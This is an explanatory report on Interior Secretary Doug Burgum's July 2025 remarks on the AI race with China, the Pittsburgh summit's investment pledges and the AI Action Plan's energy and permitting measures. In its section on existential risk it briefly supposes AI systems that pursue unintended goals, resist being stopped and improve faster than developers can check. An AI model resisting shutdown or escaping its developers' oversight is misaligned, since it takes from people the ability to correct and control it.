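# Doug Burgum at the Pittsburgh energy and AI summit and the launch of the AI Action Plan, July 2025

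## The two events and Burgum's part in them

Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, spoke at two events on artificial intelligence and energy in July 2025: the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh on July 15, and "Winning the AI Race" in Washington on July 23, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. He argued, most fully in Washington, that the United States is in an "AI arms race" with China, that electricity limits how fast the country can move, and that it therefore needs more gas and coal power and faster government approvals.

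Burgum ran Great Plains Software, a maker of accounting programs in Fargo, North Dakota, and sold it to Microsoft in 2001. He was governor of North Dakota, a large producer of oil and coal, from 2016 to 2024, and joined President Trump's cabinet in early 2025. He also chairs the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that Trump set up in 2025 to raise US energy production. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is its vice chair.

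The Interior Department manages about a fifth of the country's land, most of it in the West. It leases land and seabed to companies that drill for oil and gas or mine coal, and it decides whether power lines, pipelines, wind farms and solar farms can be built on federal land. Its decisions therefore affect the fuel supply for power plants and the sites available for data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. This role also makes Burgum one of the officials in charge of permitting, the reviews and approvals a project needs before construction. In Pittsburgh, Trump said of Burgum and Wright that "one controls the land and one controls the energy", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Addresses the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* (2025). He told the audience that he had first wanted Burgum for the energy post, but Burgum had recommended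 Wright.

The Interior Department has little to decide in Pennsylvania because the state has little federal land. Trump called Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, the most important man on the dais because Zeldin would issue permits. Burgum was in Pittsburgh chiefly as chair of the council and as an advocate.

### The Pittsburgh summit

Dave McCormick, a Republican who won his Senate seat in 2024 after a career in finance, hosted the summit at Carnegie Mellon University. The guest list included more than 60 chief executives, according to Axios's *Trump, McCormick plan $70 billion in AI, energy announcements for Pennsylvania* (2025). Among them were Darren Woods of ExxonMobil, Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, also spoke, and Trump brought four cabinet secretaries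 and David Sacks, his AI adviser.

Axios (2025) reported the next morning that the lineup favored message over debate and lacked environmental voices. *Trump came to Pittsburgh to promote AI in Pennsylvania* (The Allegheny Front, 2025) reported that protesters gathered outside and that more than 30 Carnegie Mellon faculty members had signed a letter against hosting the event, mainly because of Trump's cuts to science funding and his treatment of foreign students. Brendan Bechtel, who runs the construction company Bechtel, raised a problem from the stage, saying that executive orders alone could not fix permitting and that Congress would have to pass a bipartisan law.

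Burgum appeared twice. Joe Pittman, the majority leader of the Pennsylvania Senate, interviewed him one-on-one earlier in the day, according to City & State's *'This is a competition we have to win'* (2025). The president's roundtable began at 3:37 p.m. in the university's McConomy Auditorium, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at the Inaugural Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* (2025). It lasted about an hour, and Trump spoke for half of it. Near the end, McCormick called for a "lightning round" of cabinet members. Burgum spoke last, for 96 seconds, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Wright.

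Burgum spent much of the minute-and-a-half statement praising Trump. He credited tax cuts, deregulation and faster permitting with drawing capital into the country, and energy production with lowering inflation, but gave no figures for either. He then named two threats that Trump had identified, an Iranian nuclear weapon and "losing the AI arms race to China", and treated both as matters of national security. He said Trump had dealt with the first a few weeks before, meaning the American strikes on Iran in June, and was now helping to deal with the second.

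The more original part came after that. A kilowatt of electricity, Burgum said, is worth more today than at any time in history, because Pennsylvania can turn its gas into electricity and the electricity into "intelligence". The gain goes to every industry that uses the intelligence, he argued, and not only to the company that owns the data center. (A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, and Burgum's yardstick for it is the demand of Denver.)

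Pennsylvanians had reason to ask who would benefit. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, promised 175 permanent jobs at its $6 billion data center in Lancaster, or one for every $34 million. For the benefit to be large, most of it has to come from the use of AI, as Burgum said. But customers can use a Lancaster data center from anywhere, so his argument is stronger for the country as a whole than for the area around the building. The local benefits are mainly gas revenue, taxes and construction work.

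### What the $90 billion contained

The summit's headline investment figure rose during the day. That morning, Kim and Levy (2025), in *Sen. David McCormick on the battle for AI innovation*, reported roughly $70 billion and noted that neither the White House nor McCormick's office had given a breakdown. By the afternoon, McCormick was saying $90 billion. Minutes later, Trump said more than $92 billion from 20 companies, which he divided into over $56 billion for energy and over $36 billion for data centers, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *$90B+ in private investments aim to turn PA into nation's nucleus*.

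*More than $90 billion in investments announced* (2025), from the local news site TalkErie.com, lists all the pledges. The dollar figures add up to about $93.5 billion without a $15 billion data center hub near Carlisle, which McCormick's office later described as previewed at the summit but not announced. Without the hub, the data center pledges also match Trump's figure of $36 billion: $25 billion from the investment firm Blackstone, $6 billion from CoreWeave and $5 billion from Energy Capital Partners. That total counts all of Blackstone's money as data center investment, although its pledge also covers energy infrastructure.

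The energy items total $57.5 billion, but that includes $6 billion in "economic impact" that Westinghouse, the reactor company, expects in southwestern Pennsylvania if it has ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Westinghouse's Dan Sumner told the roundtable that the reactors would be built across the United States. Without the $6 billion, which is not investment, the energy items total $51.5 billion, less than Trump's figure.

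Other entries include spending that is not for construction. The $15 billion listed for Homer City, a former coal plant east of Pittsburgh, is what its developer expects to pay for Pennsylvania gas under what was then an agreement in principle. Capital Power's $3 billion, spread over ten years, includes $2 billion of gas purchases. Google's $3 billion deal with Brookfield, which owns two hydroelectric dams, is a 20-year contract for power. Together these purchases make up about $20 billion, more than a fifth of the total. FirstEnergy, a utility, accounts for another $15 billion, which covers building and operating an expanded grid in 56 of the state's 67 counties.

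The Associated Press, in *Trump promotes major tech, energy investments in Pa* (2025), reported on the day of the summit that some of the listed investments were not new. About seven months later, the news site Technical.ly (2026) reviewed the pledges and found that some dated from the Biden administration and that some companies would not confirm the amounts McCormick's office had given for them. One of those companies was Constellation Energy, listed as investing $2.4 billion to raise the output of its Limerick nuclear plant. The original list had already made the extra power there conditional on customers signing up.

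A total of this kind combines new buildings, fuel bills, routine utility spending and one consultant-style estimate of economic impact, which shouldn't be added together. It is a fair sign of how many companies wanted to take part, but it overstates the new capital flowing into Pennsylvania. Nobody can say by how much without the companies' own accounts.

### The pledges by late 2026

Shapiro told reporters at the summit that the state would hold the companies to their commitments. A year later, Sen. Dave McCormick's office reported in *One Year Later, Pennsylvania's Energy and Innovation Summit Investments Are on Track* (2026) that 19 of 20 investments were on track. The table lists the main investments, with their status from the accompanying *2025 Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

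| Project | Pledge in July 2025 | Status in July 2026, by McCormick's office |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone and QTS, Luzerne County | $25 billion for data centers and energy | Purchase of about 1,700 acres complete; campus "moving forward" |
| CoreWeave, Lancaster | $6 billion data center of up to 300 megawatts | First phase under construction |
| Homer City, Indiana County | $15 billion of gas purchases for over 4 gigawatts | Power plant under construction; first power due in 2028 |
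| FirstEnergy, statewide | $15 billion for the grid | Upgrades under way; wider regional plan now about $36 billion |
| Data center hub near Carlisle | $15 billion, 1.3 gigawatts | Under construction, with room for nearly 1.8 gigawatts |
| Frontier Group, Shippingport | $3.2 billion to convert a coal plant to gas | On track for over 3.5 gigawatts; another investor plans a $10 billion data center beside it |
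| Constellation, Limerick | $2.4 billion for 340 more megawatts | Work proceeding; federal approval for new digital controls |
| Westinghouse | Ten reactors under construction by 2030 | $17.5 billion in federal financing |
| Energy Capital Partners, York County | $5 billion data center | Site sold, "awaiting further developments" |

The summit's host was assessing the results of his own event, and his "on track" category is generous. It includes Westinghouse's reactors, for which his office could cite funding and a federal partnership but no start of construction. The office listed no large new power plant or data center as finished, though plants of this size take years to build and only twelve months had passed. But Technical.ly had found in early 2026 that some companies had shared no public updates and that local opposition to several projects had grown. The only project that has clearly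 fallen through is the York County data center.

Homer City is the project with the best outside evidence, and construction is under way. The coal plant there closed in 2023, and the developer announced the gas plant in April 2025, three months before the summit. The state approved its air permit in November 2025. By October 2026 more than 2,000 people were working on the plant, then the largest gas-fired power plant under construction in the country, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). The Pittsburgh television station WPXI reported in *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) that the first two of seven turbines were on their foundations in November 2026, and put the cost of the whole project at $10 billion.

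The plant's customer is less certain. Amazon confirmed its interest only in August 2026, more than a year after the summit. It wants to put 36 data centers next to the plant. Indiana County has until January 12, 2027 to review the plan, according to the timeline in *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026) by Concerned Residents of Western PA, a group that opposes the project. Court challenges to the plant's air permit are still pending, and the plant also needs a change to its wastewater permit.

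The plant's owners have also applied for a loan guarantee from the Department of Energy, which has finished its environmental review of the application, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). The owners aim to start producing power in early 2028. At most 0.8 of the plant's 4.4 gigawatts will go to the public grid, and the rest is for the data centers. Burgum recommended this arrangement, known as co-location, in Washington a week after the summit.

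### The Washington event and the AI Action Plan

The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted "Winning the AI Race." The podcast's four presenters, including Sacks, are technology investors, and the forum brings together Silicon Valley and Congress. The speakers included Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump closed the day with a speech and signed three executive orders on AI.

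The White House's AI Action Plan has three pillars. The first, "Accelerate AI Innovation", aims to remove rules that slow AI companies down and to get government and industry to use their products. The second, "Build American AI Infrastructure", covers data centers, chip factories, permits and the power grid, and is the closest to Burgum's work. The third, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", aims to sell American AI to allies while keeping the most advanced chips from China.

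Burgum and Wright shared the stage for about 17 minutes, between Bessent and Lutnick. Wright spoke more, partly because one of the hosts kept pressing him on solar power. Burgum spoke for roughly six minutes. He compared Chinese and American power production, said nuclear power would not help in the next two years, and finished by discussing jobs and where to build.

He also described the National Energy Dominance Council as a neutral party that maps supply chain shortages and tells turbine makers to raise their output, because some of them doubt that the demand is real. The council had discussed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. Burgum said anyone who needed power for an AI project should call the council, since it was not a group that writes papers.

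He asked the audience to drop the term "data center" as well. Burgum prefers Huang's name, "AI factory", because a building that runs AI manufactures intelligence for general use, while an ordinary data center processes a shopping order or an insurance claim for the two or three parties involved. The name helps his case by repeating the point about shared benefits made in Pittsburgh and by grouping the buildings with steel mills, which politicians of both parties like to see built.

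In Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, an unedited machine transcript of the session, Burgum appears to put the sum announced in Pittsburgh at $15 trillion. That would be more than 160 times Trump's figure of $92 billion and about half the yearly output of the US economy. The transcript is poor evidence for exact words, since the year 2040 appears in it as "02/1940" and "capital" as "vatsal".

Burgum had just been talking about tariffs and foreign companies bringing investment back to the United States. He most likely meant the $16 trillion that he had heard both Trump and Lutnick cite at the Pittsburgh roundtable eight days earlier as the investment coming into the whole country, and either he or the software mixed it up with the Pennsylvania pledges.

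## Losing the AI race as an existential threat

At the Pittsburgh roundtable, Burgum called an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI arms race "a couple of threats". He described the same two threats more strongly elsewhere at the summit, saying the administration had identified early on "two existential threats, and neither one of them is climate change", according to *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, a statement by Climate Power, a campaign group that opposes Trump's energy policy.

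Climate Power placed the remark at "yesterday's AI summit", which could mean either of the July events. But Burgum mentioned neither Iran nor existential threats on the Washington stage, and his 15 sentences in Roll Call's transcript of the Pittsburgh roundtable don't mention climate change, so he probably made the remark in his interview with Joe Pittman earlier on July 15. Inside Climate News' *Trump Hails $90 Billion in Corporate Investment* quotes several other things he said in Pittsburgh that are also missing from the roundtable, including a bet that "Russian psyops" were behind much of what he called "climate extremism". In January he had made a narrower claim to senators, that Russia had spent ten years persuading Germany and other European countries to close power plants and buy Russian gas, but Russia's interest in selling gas to Germany doesn't explain why American scientists worry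 about warming.

### A claim he has repeated since January 2025

At Burgum's confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, asked him about permits for three coal mines. Burgum answered that without more baseload power the country would lose the AI arms race to China. He said this would have "direct impacts on our national security and the future of this country", according to the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Burgum Nomination* (2025).

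By April he had begun calling defeat in the AI race an existential threat and comparing it with climate change. At a conference in Washington held by the news outlet Semafor, he complained that governments had built energy policy around "a degree of temperature change in 2100". He said the real existential threat was a nuclear weapon or losing the AI arms race to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. When he spoke in Pittsburgh, he had been making this argument for about three months, since before the American strikes on Iran.

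Burgum went furthest in September 2025, at the Gastech conference in Milan, where he told reporters, "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race", according to *Burgum*, an E&E News article by Schonhardt and Hiar (2025). He no longer included Iran in the comparison. At a gas conference in Erie, Pennsylvania, he returned to a more general version, naming the spread of nuclear weapons and the AI arms race, according to the Washington Examiner's *The shale solution*.

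After Milan, Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department how the technology race threatens people's existence. Spokesperson Aubrie Spady did not answer, but called the questions "sensational and ill-informed" and wrote that winning was "critical to America now, and for generations to come". "Critical" is a weaker claim than "existential". Her appeal to future generations fits badly with Burgum's remarks in Milan, where he asked people to focus on the humans alive today, according to TechRadar's *What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race*.

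Burgum said in Pittsburgh that Trump had taken care of the Iranian threat, but the United States was at war with Iran about seven months later. Burgum called that war a gift to the world in a 2026 speech to the oil industry, according to News From The States' *Burgum touts AI data centers*.

### Intelligence manufacturing

Burgum gives AI this much weight because he sees it as an input to everything else. "Don't call them data centers, please," he said in Pittsburgh, according to Inside Climate News. "It's intelligence manufacturing." He called the intelligence "the base productivity gain for every industry" and said much the same at the roundtable. In January he had told the senators that a country that manufactures less intelligence than its adversaries will feel it in every job and every company. In the 2026 speech he also promoted AI as a way for North Dakota to turn its gas into intelligence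 and ship it out by fiber-optic cable, which he said nobody had yet worked out how to protest.

His Washington version, the "AI factory", depends on a contrast between AI, which he called "general purpose technology", and computers that process a purchase or a health claim for two or three parties. This contrast is too sharp, because ordinary data centers run payroll, email and engineering software for every industry. Burgum, who made his money in accounting software, said in the same session that software had extended human capability more than anything else in our lifetimes. An AI model that fills in a health claim also serves the same few parties as the older program did. AI is new in how many different tasks one system can do, which is a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one.

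"Manufacturing" also suggests a product that a country can count, like tons of steel, but intelligence has no such unit. One correct answer from a strong model can be worth more than a million wrong ones from a weak model, so a country could run far more AI than its rival and still be behind. Burgum talks about making more intelligence, while most people who talk about an American lead mean that the best American models are better.

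### The argument, step by step

Burgum never set out his argument in full, but his remarks add up to something like this:

1. AI raises output in every other industry.
2. The country that makes the most AI gains lasting power over the rest.
3. A country that falls behind cannot undo the loss, while warming is solvable.
4. Losing the AI arms race is therefore an existential threat, and climate change is not.

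The claim about productivity is the most plausible, although in July 2025 it was still a forecast. Burgum told the Pittsburgh roundtable that AI would bring the biggest change in human productivity in history. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful, saying that in his "perfect world, which never happens", the AI spending boom would give way to a productivity boom in 2026, according to Speak's transcript.

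Higher productivity does not by itself create a race, however. Burgum said that intelligence "lifts everybody that uses it". If so, an American hospital gains from a good Chinese model and a Chinese factory gains from a good American one, just as both countries gained from the electric motor. It matters who makes the technology only if the maker can withhold it, spy through it or turn it into weapons. All three are real possibilities, and weapons are the best reason to speak of a threat, but Burgum made none of these arguments at the roundtable or in Washington.

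We also have little evidence so far that a lead in AI lasts. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. His case against regulation gave him a reason to make the lead sound fragile. Even so, his figure casts some doubt on the idea that a lead brings lasting power. If the United States has led for years and China is still less than a year behind, it is not obvious why a Chinese lead would be more secure.

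In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense technology company Anduril, on why a lead in AI is harder to close than a lead in missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. Brose argues that AI is different because better AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The leader then improves faster than everyone behind it, and it can become "impossible for you to ever catch up".

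Brose's company sells AI-driven weapons systems, so he has a commercial interest in the race, but his argument is a serious one and supplies the mechanism that Burgum left out. The argument holds only if each generation of AI speeds up the next by more than rivals can gain from copying, hiring and published research. A gap of six to nine months suggests that rivals could still follow in mid-2026. That doesn't refute Brose, because his prediction is about AI that does much of the work of improving itself.

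Burgum's argument also implies that the race has a finish line, the point at which the leader pulls away for good, but he has never named one. In the Washington Examiner's *Burgum says 'Build, baby, build' for workers and the energy industry*, he called AI "the new arms race" and said the United States must win it. The Pittsburgh summit had a panel titled "The AI Race and How to Win It", according to the program from Senator McCormick's office, *Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* (2025). The space race could end with a Moon landing, but the nuclear arms race had no such end point. The United States built the bomb first, the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, and both went on building for decades. Without a finish line, a country can be behind one year and ahead a few years later. "Winning" then becomes a reason to build power plants indefinitely, since no amount is enough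 to win for good.

### Is warming the solvable one?

In Milan, Burgum said of rising temperatures that he was worried about the next generation, "but that's all solvable". He had explained how at his confirmation hearing, when Mazie Hirono, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, challenged the claim in his written testimony that Trump's energy policy would "end wars abroad". Hirono said that burning more fossil fuel could cause wars, and she cited two former defense secretaries. James Mattis had told senators in 2017 that climate change was affecting stability in places where American troops operate, and Chuck Hagel had called it a "threat multiplier" in 2014. Burgum replied that he was not aware of that specific testimony, and that carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, could eliminate harmful emissions. Hirono called his position troubling.

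She did not dispute Burgum's claim about AI, and nothing she said shows that the AI arms race is less dangerous than he thinks. But if two defense secretaries counted climate change as a security problem, Burgum needs a better reason for leaving it off his list than the existence of carbon capture. Capture costs money, and power companies have little reason to pay for it unless a law or subsidy gives them one. In Washington, Chris Wright sat beside Burgum and said the administration would scrap a rule that would have required capture at gas plants. Wright accepted that carbon dioxide had warmed the planet but said this was not among the world's top five problems.

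Burgum has shown some concern about emissions. As governor, he planned to make North Dakota carbon neutral by 2030 (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*). When senators at the hearing asked whether climate change was a problem, he called it a "global phenomenon".

His "one degree" is also hard to interpret. Schonhardt and Hiar pointed out that the world has already warmed by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius, so he must either mean a further degree or be using an old number. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so temperatures will not fall quickly when emissions stop. If an existential threat is one that nobody can undo, warming fits that definition better than a lead of six to nine months in AI.

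### Danger from a rival and danger from AI

An existential threat to a country is one that could end it, and losing first place seldom does that. Britain lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany around 1900 and remained independent and rich. For the loss of the AI lead to be existential, China would have to use its lead to disarm or coerce the United States, for instance by finding and disabling American nuclear forces. Someone could make that case, but neither Burgum nor his department did.

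In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, "existential risk" usually refers instead to a danger from the AI systems themselves, one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A highly capable system, whether American or Chinese, might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it.

The two meanings lead to opposite advice, because delay is dangerous if the threat is losing to China, but rushing is dangerous if the threat is the technology itself, which developers need time to test. Thiessen takes Burgum's side and calls an American slowdown "the real AI threat to humanity". Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned instead that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks*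 (2026) argues that an administration that treats American primacy as a matter of national security can oppose any slowing of AI as strategically dangerous.

Brose's argument is the best case that losing the race would be permanent, but it also gives reason to worry about the winner's systems. AI that improves itself too fast for China to catch up may also improve too fast for its own developers to check.

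Burgum did not mention this danger at the Pittsburgh roundtable or on the Washington stage, and it does not appear in the other Pittsburgh remarks that Inside Climate News and Climate Power quoted. His job covers land and energy, and the hosts in Washington asked him about power and jobs. But Governor Josh Shapiro, who was also there to attract investment, told the Pittsburgh audience that AI carried "incredible national security risks" as well as opportunity.

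The White House's AI Action Plan goes further. Its first pillar acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to trust in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends government research on understanding and controlling models. The third pillar warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and recommends that a Commerce Department center test models for those risks. Even the infrastructure pillar has sections on protecting AI systems from tampering and responding when they fail.

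These passages deal mostly with misuse and unreliable models, and only the research on control comes close to addressing the worry about systems that people cannot stop. The plan sets no level of danger at which a company would have to slow down. It describes the stakes of the race more modestly than Burgum does. The White House argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

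## Electricity as the limit on AI, and the plan's infrastructure pillar

Burgum says the United States needs more electricity to compete in the AI arms race. "We can lead in technology, but we haven't been leading on electric production," he said in Washington, according to Speak's transcript. One of the hosts had just told him that the United States had about one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of generating capacity and would have two by 2040, while China would go from three to eight. The host added that China was building the equivalent of the whole American power system every eighteen months.

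### The power gap with China

The starting figures are about right. At the end of 2024 the United States had a little over 1.2 terawatts of generating capacity and China had about 3.3. The eighteen-month figure is wrong, even on the host's own numbers. If China grows from three to eight terawatts over fifteen years, it adds a third of a terawatt a year, so it would need about three years to add as much capacity as the United States has. China would still be building five times as fast as the United States, which adds about 67 gigawatts a year on the same forecast.

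Burgum said China had added 94 gigawatts of coal power in the previous year, enough to power 94 cities the size of Denver. China began building about that much in 2024 but finished only about 30 gigawatts.

Comparing capacity also exaggerates China's lead over the United States. Capacity is what power plants could produce if they all ran at full power, and a growing share of China's plants are wind and solar farms, which can't do that all the time. China generates a little over twice as much electricity as the United States, for four times as many people, and its factories use most of it.

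The infrastructure pillar of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a similar overstatement, that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s". Generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980. Electricity demand did stall for about fifteen years from the mid-2000s, which gave utilities little reason to build quickly.

### Does electricity set the pace?

China's best models were still some months behind American ones in late 2026, although China should be ahead if electricity decided the race. On its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House itself calls the United States the global leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models.

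The most likely reason is chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and spare power is of little use to a company that can't buy the computers to run on it. Money and skilled researchers matter too. Progress is limited by whichever input is scarcest, which can be chips in China and electricity in the United States. So Burgum may be right that electricity is the limit in the United States, but the comparison with China doesn't show it.

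National totals are a poor guide to that bottleneck. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of American electricity by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Even the top of that range would leave almost 85 percent for other users, but developers have difficulty getting several hundred megawatts to one site within a couple of years.

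The Biden White House had reached the same conclusion in January 2025. Its *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* warned that the country would struggle to keep its lead in the most advanced models unless it solved its power and permitting problems. It noted that 80 percent of American data centers were in 15 states and that local grids were already strained.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports the diagnosis. Even projects with strong political backing have to wait for power. Homer City's first electricity is expected in 2028. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 04.07.2026* (2026) gives the same date for a data center that the Energy Department is promoting at a former uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio, which is planned to draw on a new 9.2-gigawatt gas plant costing $33.3 billion. In Washington, another of the hosts told Burgum that he could not get gas turbines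 for his one-gigawatt project in Arizona.

But public opposition also stops many projects. Developers canceled data centers at a record pace in the first quarter of 2026, and projects worth more than $156 billion were blocked or stalled in 2025, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 06.02.2026* (2026). The foundation lists these figures under public opposition, but they don't separate neighbors' objections from a lack of power. Some projects surely had both problems, though more power plants would not have saved a project that a town council had voted down.

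### What the infrastructure pillar contains

The plan has more than 100 recommendations, about 30 of them in the infrastructure pillar, by the law firm Davis Polk's count. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration had designed the plan's provisions to take effect within six months to a year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*.

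The infrastructure pillar begins with permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before they make them. Categorical exclusions let an agency skip the detailed study for types of action it has already judged harmless. The White House wants new exclusions for data centers, limited to actions that "normally do not have a significant effect on the environment". That description would cover repaving an access road, but it would be much harder to apply to a data center with its own gas plant.

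FAST-41, named after part of a 2015 transportation law, is a federal process that coordinates agency reviews of large projects without canceling any reviews. The agencies involved agree on a common timetable and post it on a public dashboard, so developers can see which office is late. The White House wants the process to cover all eligible data centers and the power projects that serve them.

The pillar also includes a possible nationwide permit that would let data center developers build in wetlands and streams without notifying the government first. Other recommendations include loosening rules on air, water and contaminated land, using AI to speed up environmental reviews, and having agencies with large landholdings find sites for data centers and their power plants.

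The White House proposes to keep existing power plants open, get more out of existing power lines, and connect new plants quickly if they can run on demand. It also wants large customers to manage their consumption when the grid is short of power, and power markets to pay for reliability. Davis Polk pointed out that the plan does not specify how to change the markets. The rest of the pillar covers chip factories, secure computing for the military, cybersecurity, and training for electricians and other trades.

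These permitting changes have a limit that Burgum did not mention. NEPA applies to federal decisions, so it doesn't affect a company that builds on private land without federal money or a federal permit. The other approvals come from zoning boards, state regulators and utilities. Speaking just before Burgum, Bessent gave the example of the chipmaker TSMC struggling with local building inspectors in Arizona, a kind of red tape that the plan's permitting section would not change.

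### The permitting order of July 23

One of the three executive orders that Trump signed that day turned several of these recommendations into instructions. Under *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), a project qualifies for faster treatment if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can also designate projects, so Burgum can include one that meets none of the other tests.

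The order goes further than the plan's permitting section by telling the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies are to presume that this support alone does not trigger a NEPA review if the federal share is less than half of a project's cost. Trump also revoked Biden's January order on AI infrastructure.

By August 2026 the administration had carried out part of this program. The Army Corps of Engineers had let data center developers who need water permits skip the public notice period, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed letting developers start construction before they have an air permit.

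### Burgum's remarks and the plan

Burgum did not mention the infrastructure pillar by name onstage in Washington, but most of what he said about building corresponds to something in the pillar or the order.

Burgum said that $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion "could be" stuck in federal permitting that takes two to four years. The exclusions and FAST-41 address that complaint. He gave no source for the figure, which equals three to five years of companies' spending on AI at Bessent's estimate of $300 billion a year. Burgum was talking about the whole economy, so the sum presumably includes mines, pipelines and factories. Some of the projects would also go ahead anyway, so faster permits would bring much of this spending forward rather than create it.

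Burgum described the National Energy Dominance Council as a group that helps people build. In the plan's infrastructure pillar, the White House lists the council's creation among Trump's achievements but gives it no task. The permitting order doesn't mention the council and divides the work among departments. The council's influence comes from its members, who include the secretaries with the power to act.

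Burgum's appeal to turbine makers to raise their output fits the order better than it fits the plan, because the order makes factories that build gas turbines and other power equipment eligible for federal support.

Burgum's advice to build data centers beside the gas supply is the furthest from the plan's text. The plan recommends power plants for data centers on federal land, but it also devotes a whole section to improving the public grid, whereas Burgum was telling companies how to operate without it.

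### Co-location, step by step

Burgum told the audience to "go to where the stranded gas is" and "build the AI factory next to it." Stranded gas is gas with no pipeline to carry it to customers. Oil wells often produce gas along with oil, and a company that can't sell the gas may burn it at the well.

Usually, a pipeline carries gas from the field to a power plant, and a transmission line carries electricity from the plant to the data center. Each can cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, any one of which can delay the whole line. Burgum pointed to public opposition to pipelines, saying, "I say pipeline. You say protest."

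With co-location, the developer puts the power plant at the gas field and the data center next to the plant. The gas and electricity travel only short distances, and the data travels the long distance by fiber-optic cable. The developer avoids permits for a long pipeline and a transmission line, and also avoids the wait for a grid connection if the site runs entirely off the grid. Burgum suggested looking in the Marcellus in and around Pennsylvania, the Permian in Texas and New Mexico, and the Bakken in his home state of North Dakota.

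The idea makes sense for AI because companies can train a model far from the people who will use it. It also suits gas producers. In his 2026 speech in Bismarck, Burgum presented data centers to the oil industry as a new source of demand, according to News From The States.

But the power plant still needs an air permit and turbines, and the Arizona developer could not get turbines. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators, because it has no other source of power when a turbine fails. Output from a shale well drops steeply in its first years, so a plant meant to run for decades needs a steady supply of new wells around it. These requirements help explain why even Homer City will keep a link to the grid.

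### Grid rules and household bills

Burgum said co-location would let companies build all this and still keep electricity rates down for households and small businesses, because it adds to supply. But a plant that runs wholly off the grid adds nothing to the public supply. At best it leaves other customers' bills unchanged, and it may raise them slightly by competing with utilities for gas and turbines.

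A co-located data center that stays connected to the grid is a harder case because it uses the grid mostly as backup. If it pays only for the power it takes, other customers cover most of the cost of keeping lines and plants ready for it. If it buys the output of an existing plant, the grid loses that supply and someone has to replace it. In February 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, ordered action on these issues, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. In December it told PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and all or part of twelve other states, to create new kinds of service for such customers.

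The day before the White House released the plan, PJM announced that it would spend a record $16 billion to secure power supplies, according to E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*. PJM's customers eventually pay for this spending.

The evidence on whether data centers raise household electricity rates was still disputed in 2026. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* (2026) found that they were not yet a major driver of higher residential rates. The institute is close to Trump and wants more power plants, so the finding suits its position. The finding is also national, and an average can hide a sharp rise in a region with many data centers. Even so, the institute wants data centers to build, bring or buy their own power and pay for the wires that serve them, and it urges lawmakers to protect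 other customers now. Neither the infrastructure pillar nor the permitting order has a rule on who pays.

### Data centers on federal land

The plan's recommendation on federal land has given Burgum the most to do. Trump's order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer companies the approvals they need for sites the two secretaries identify.

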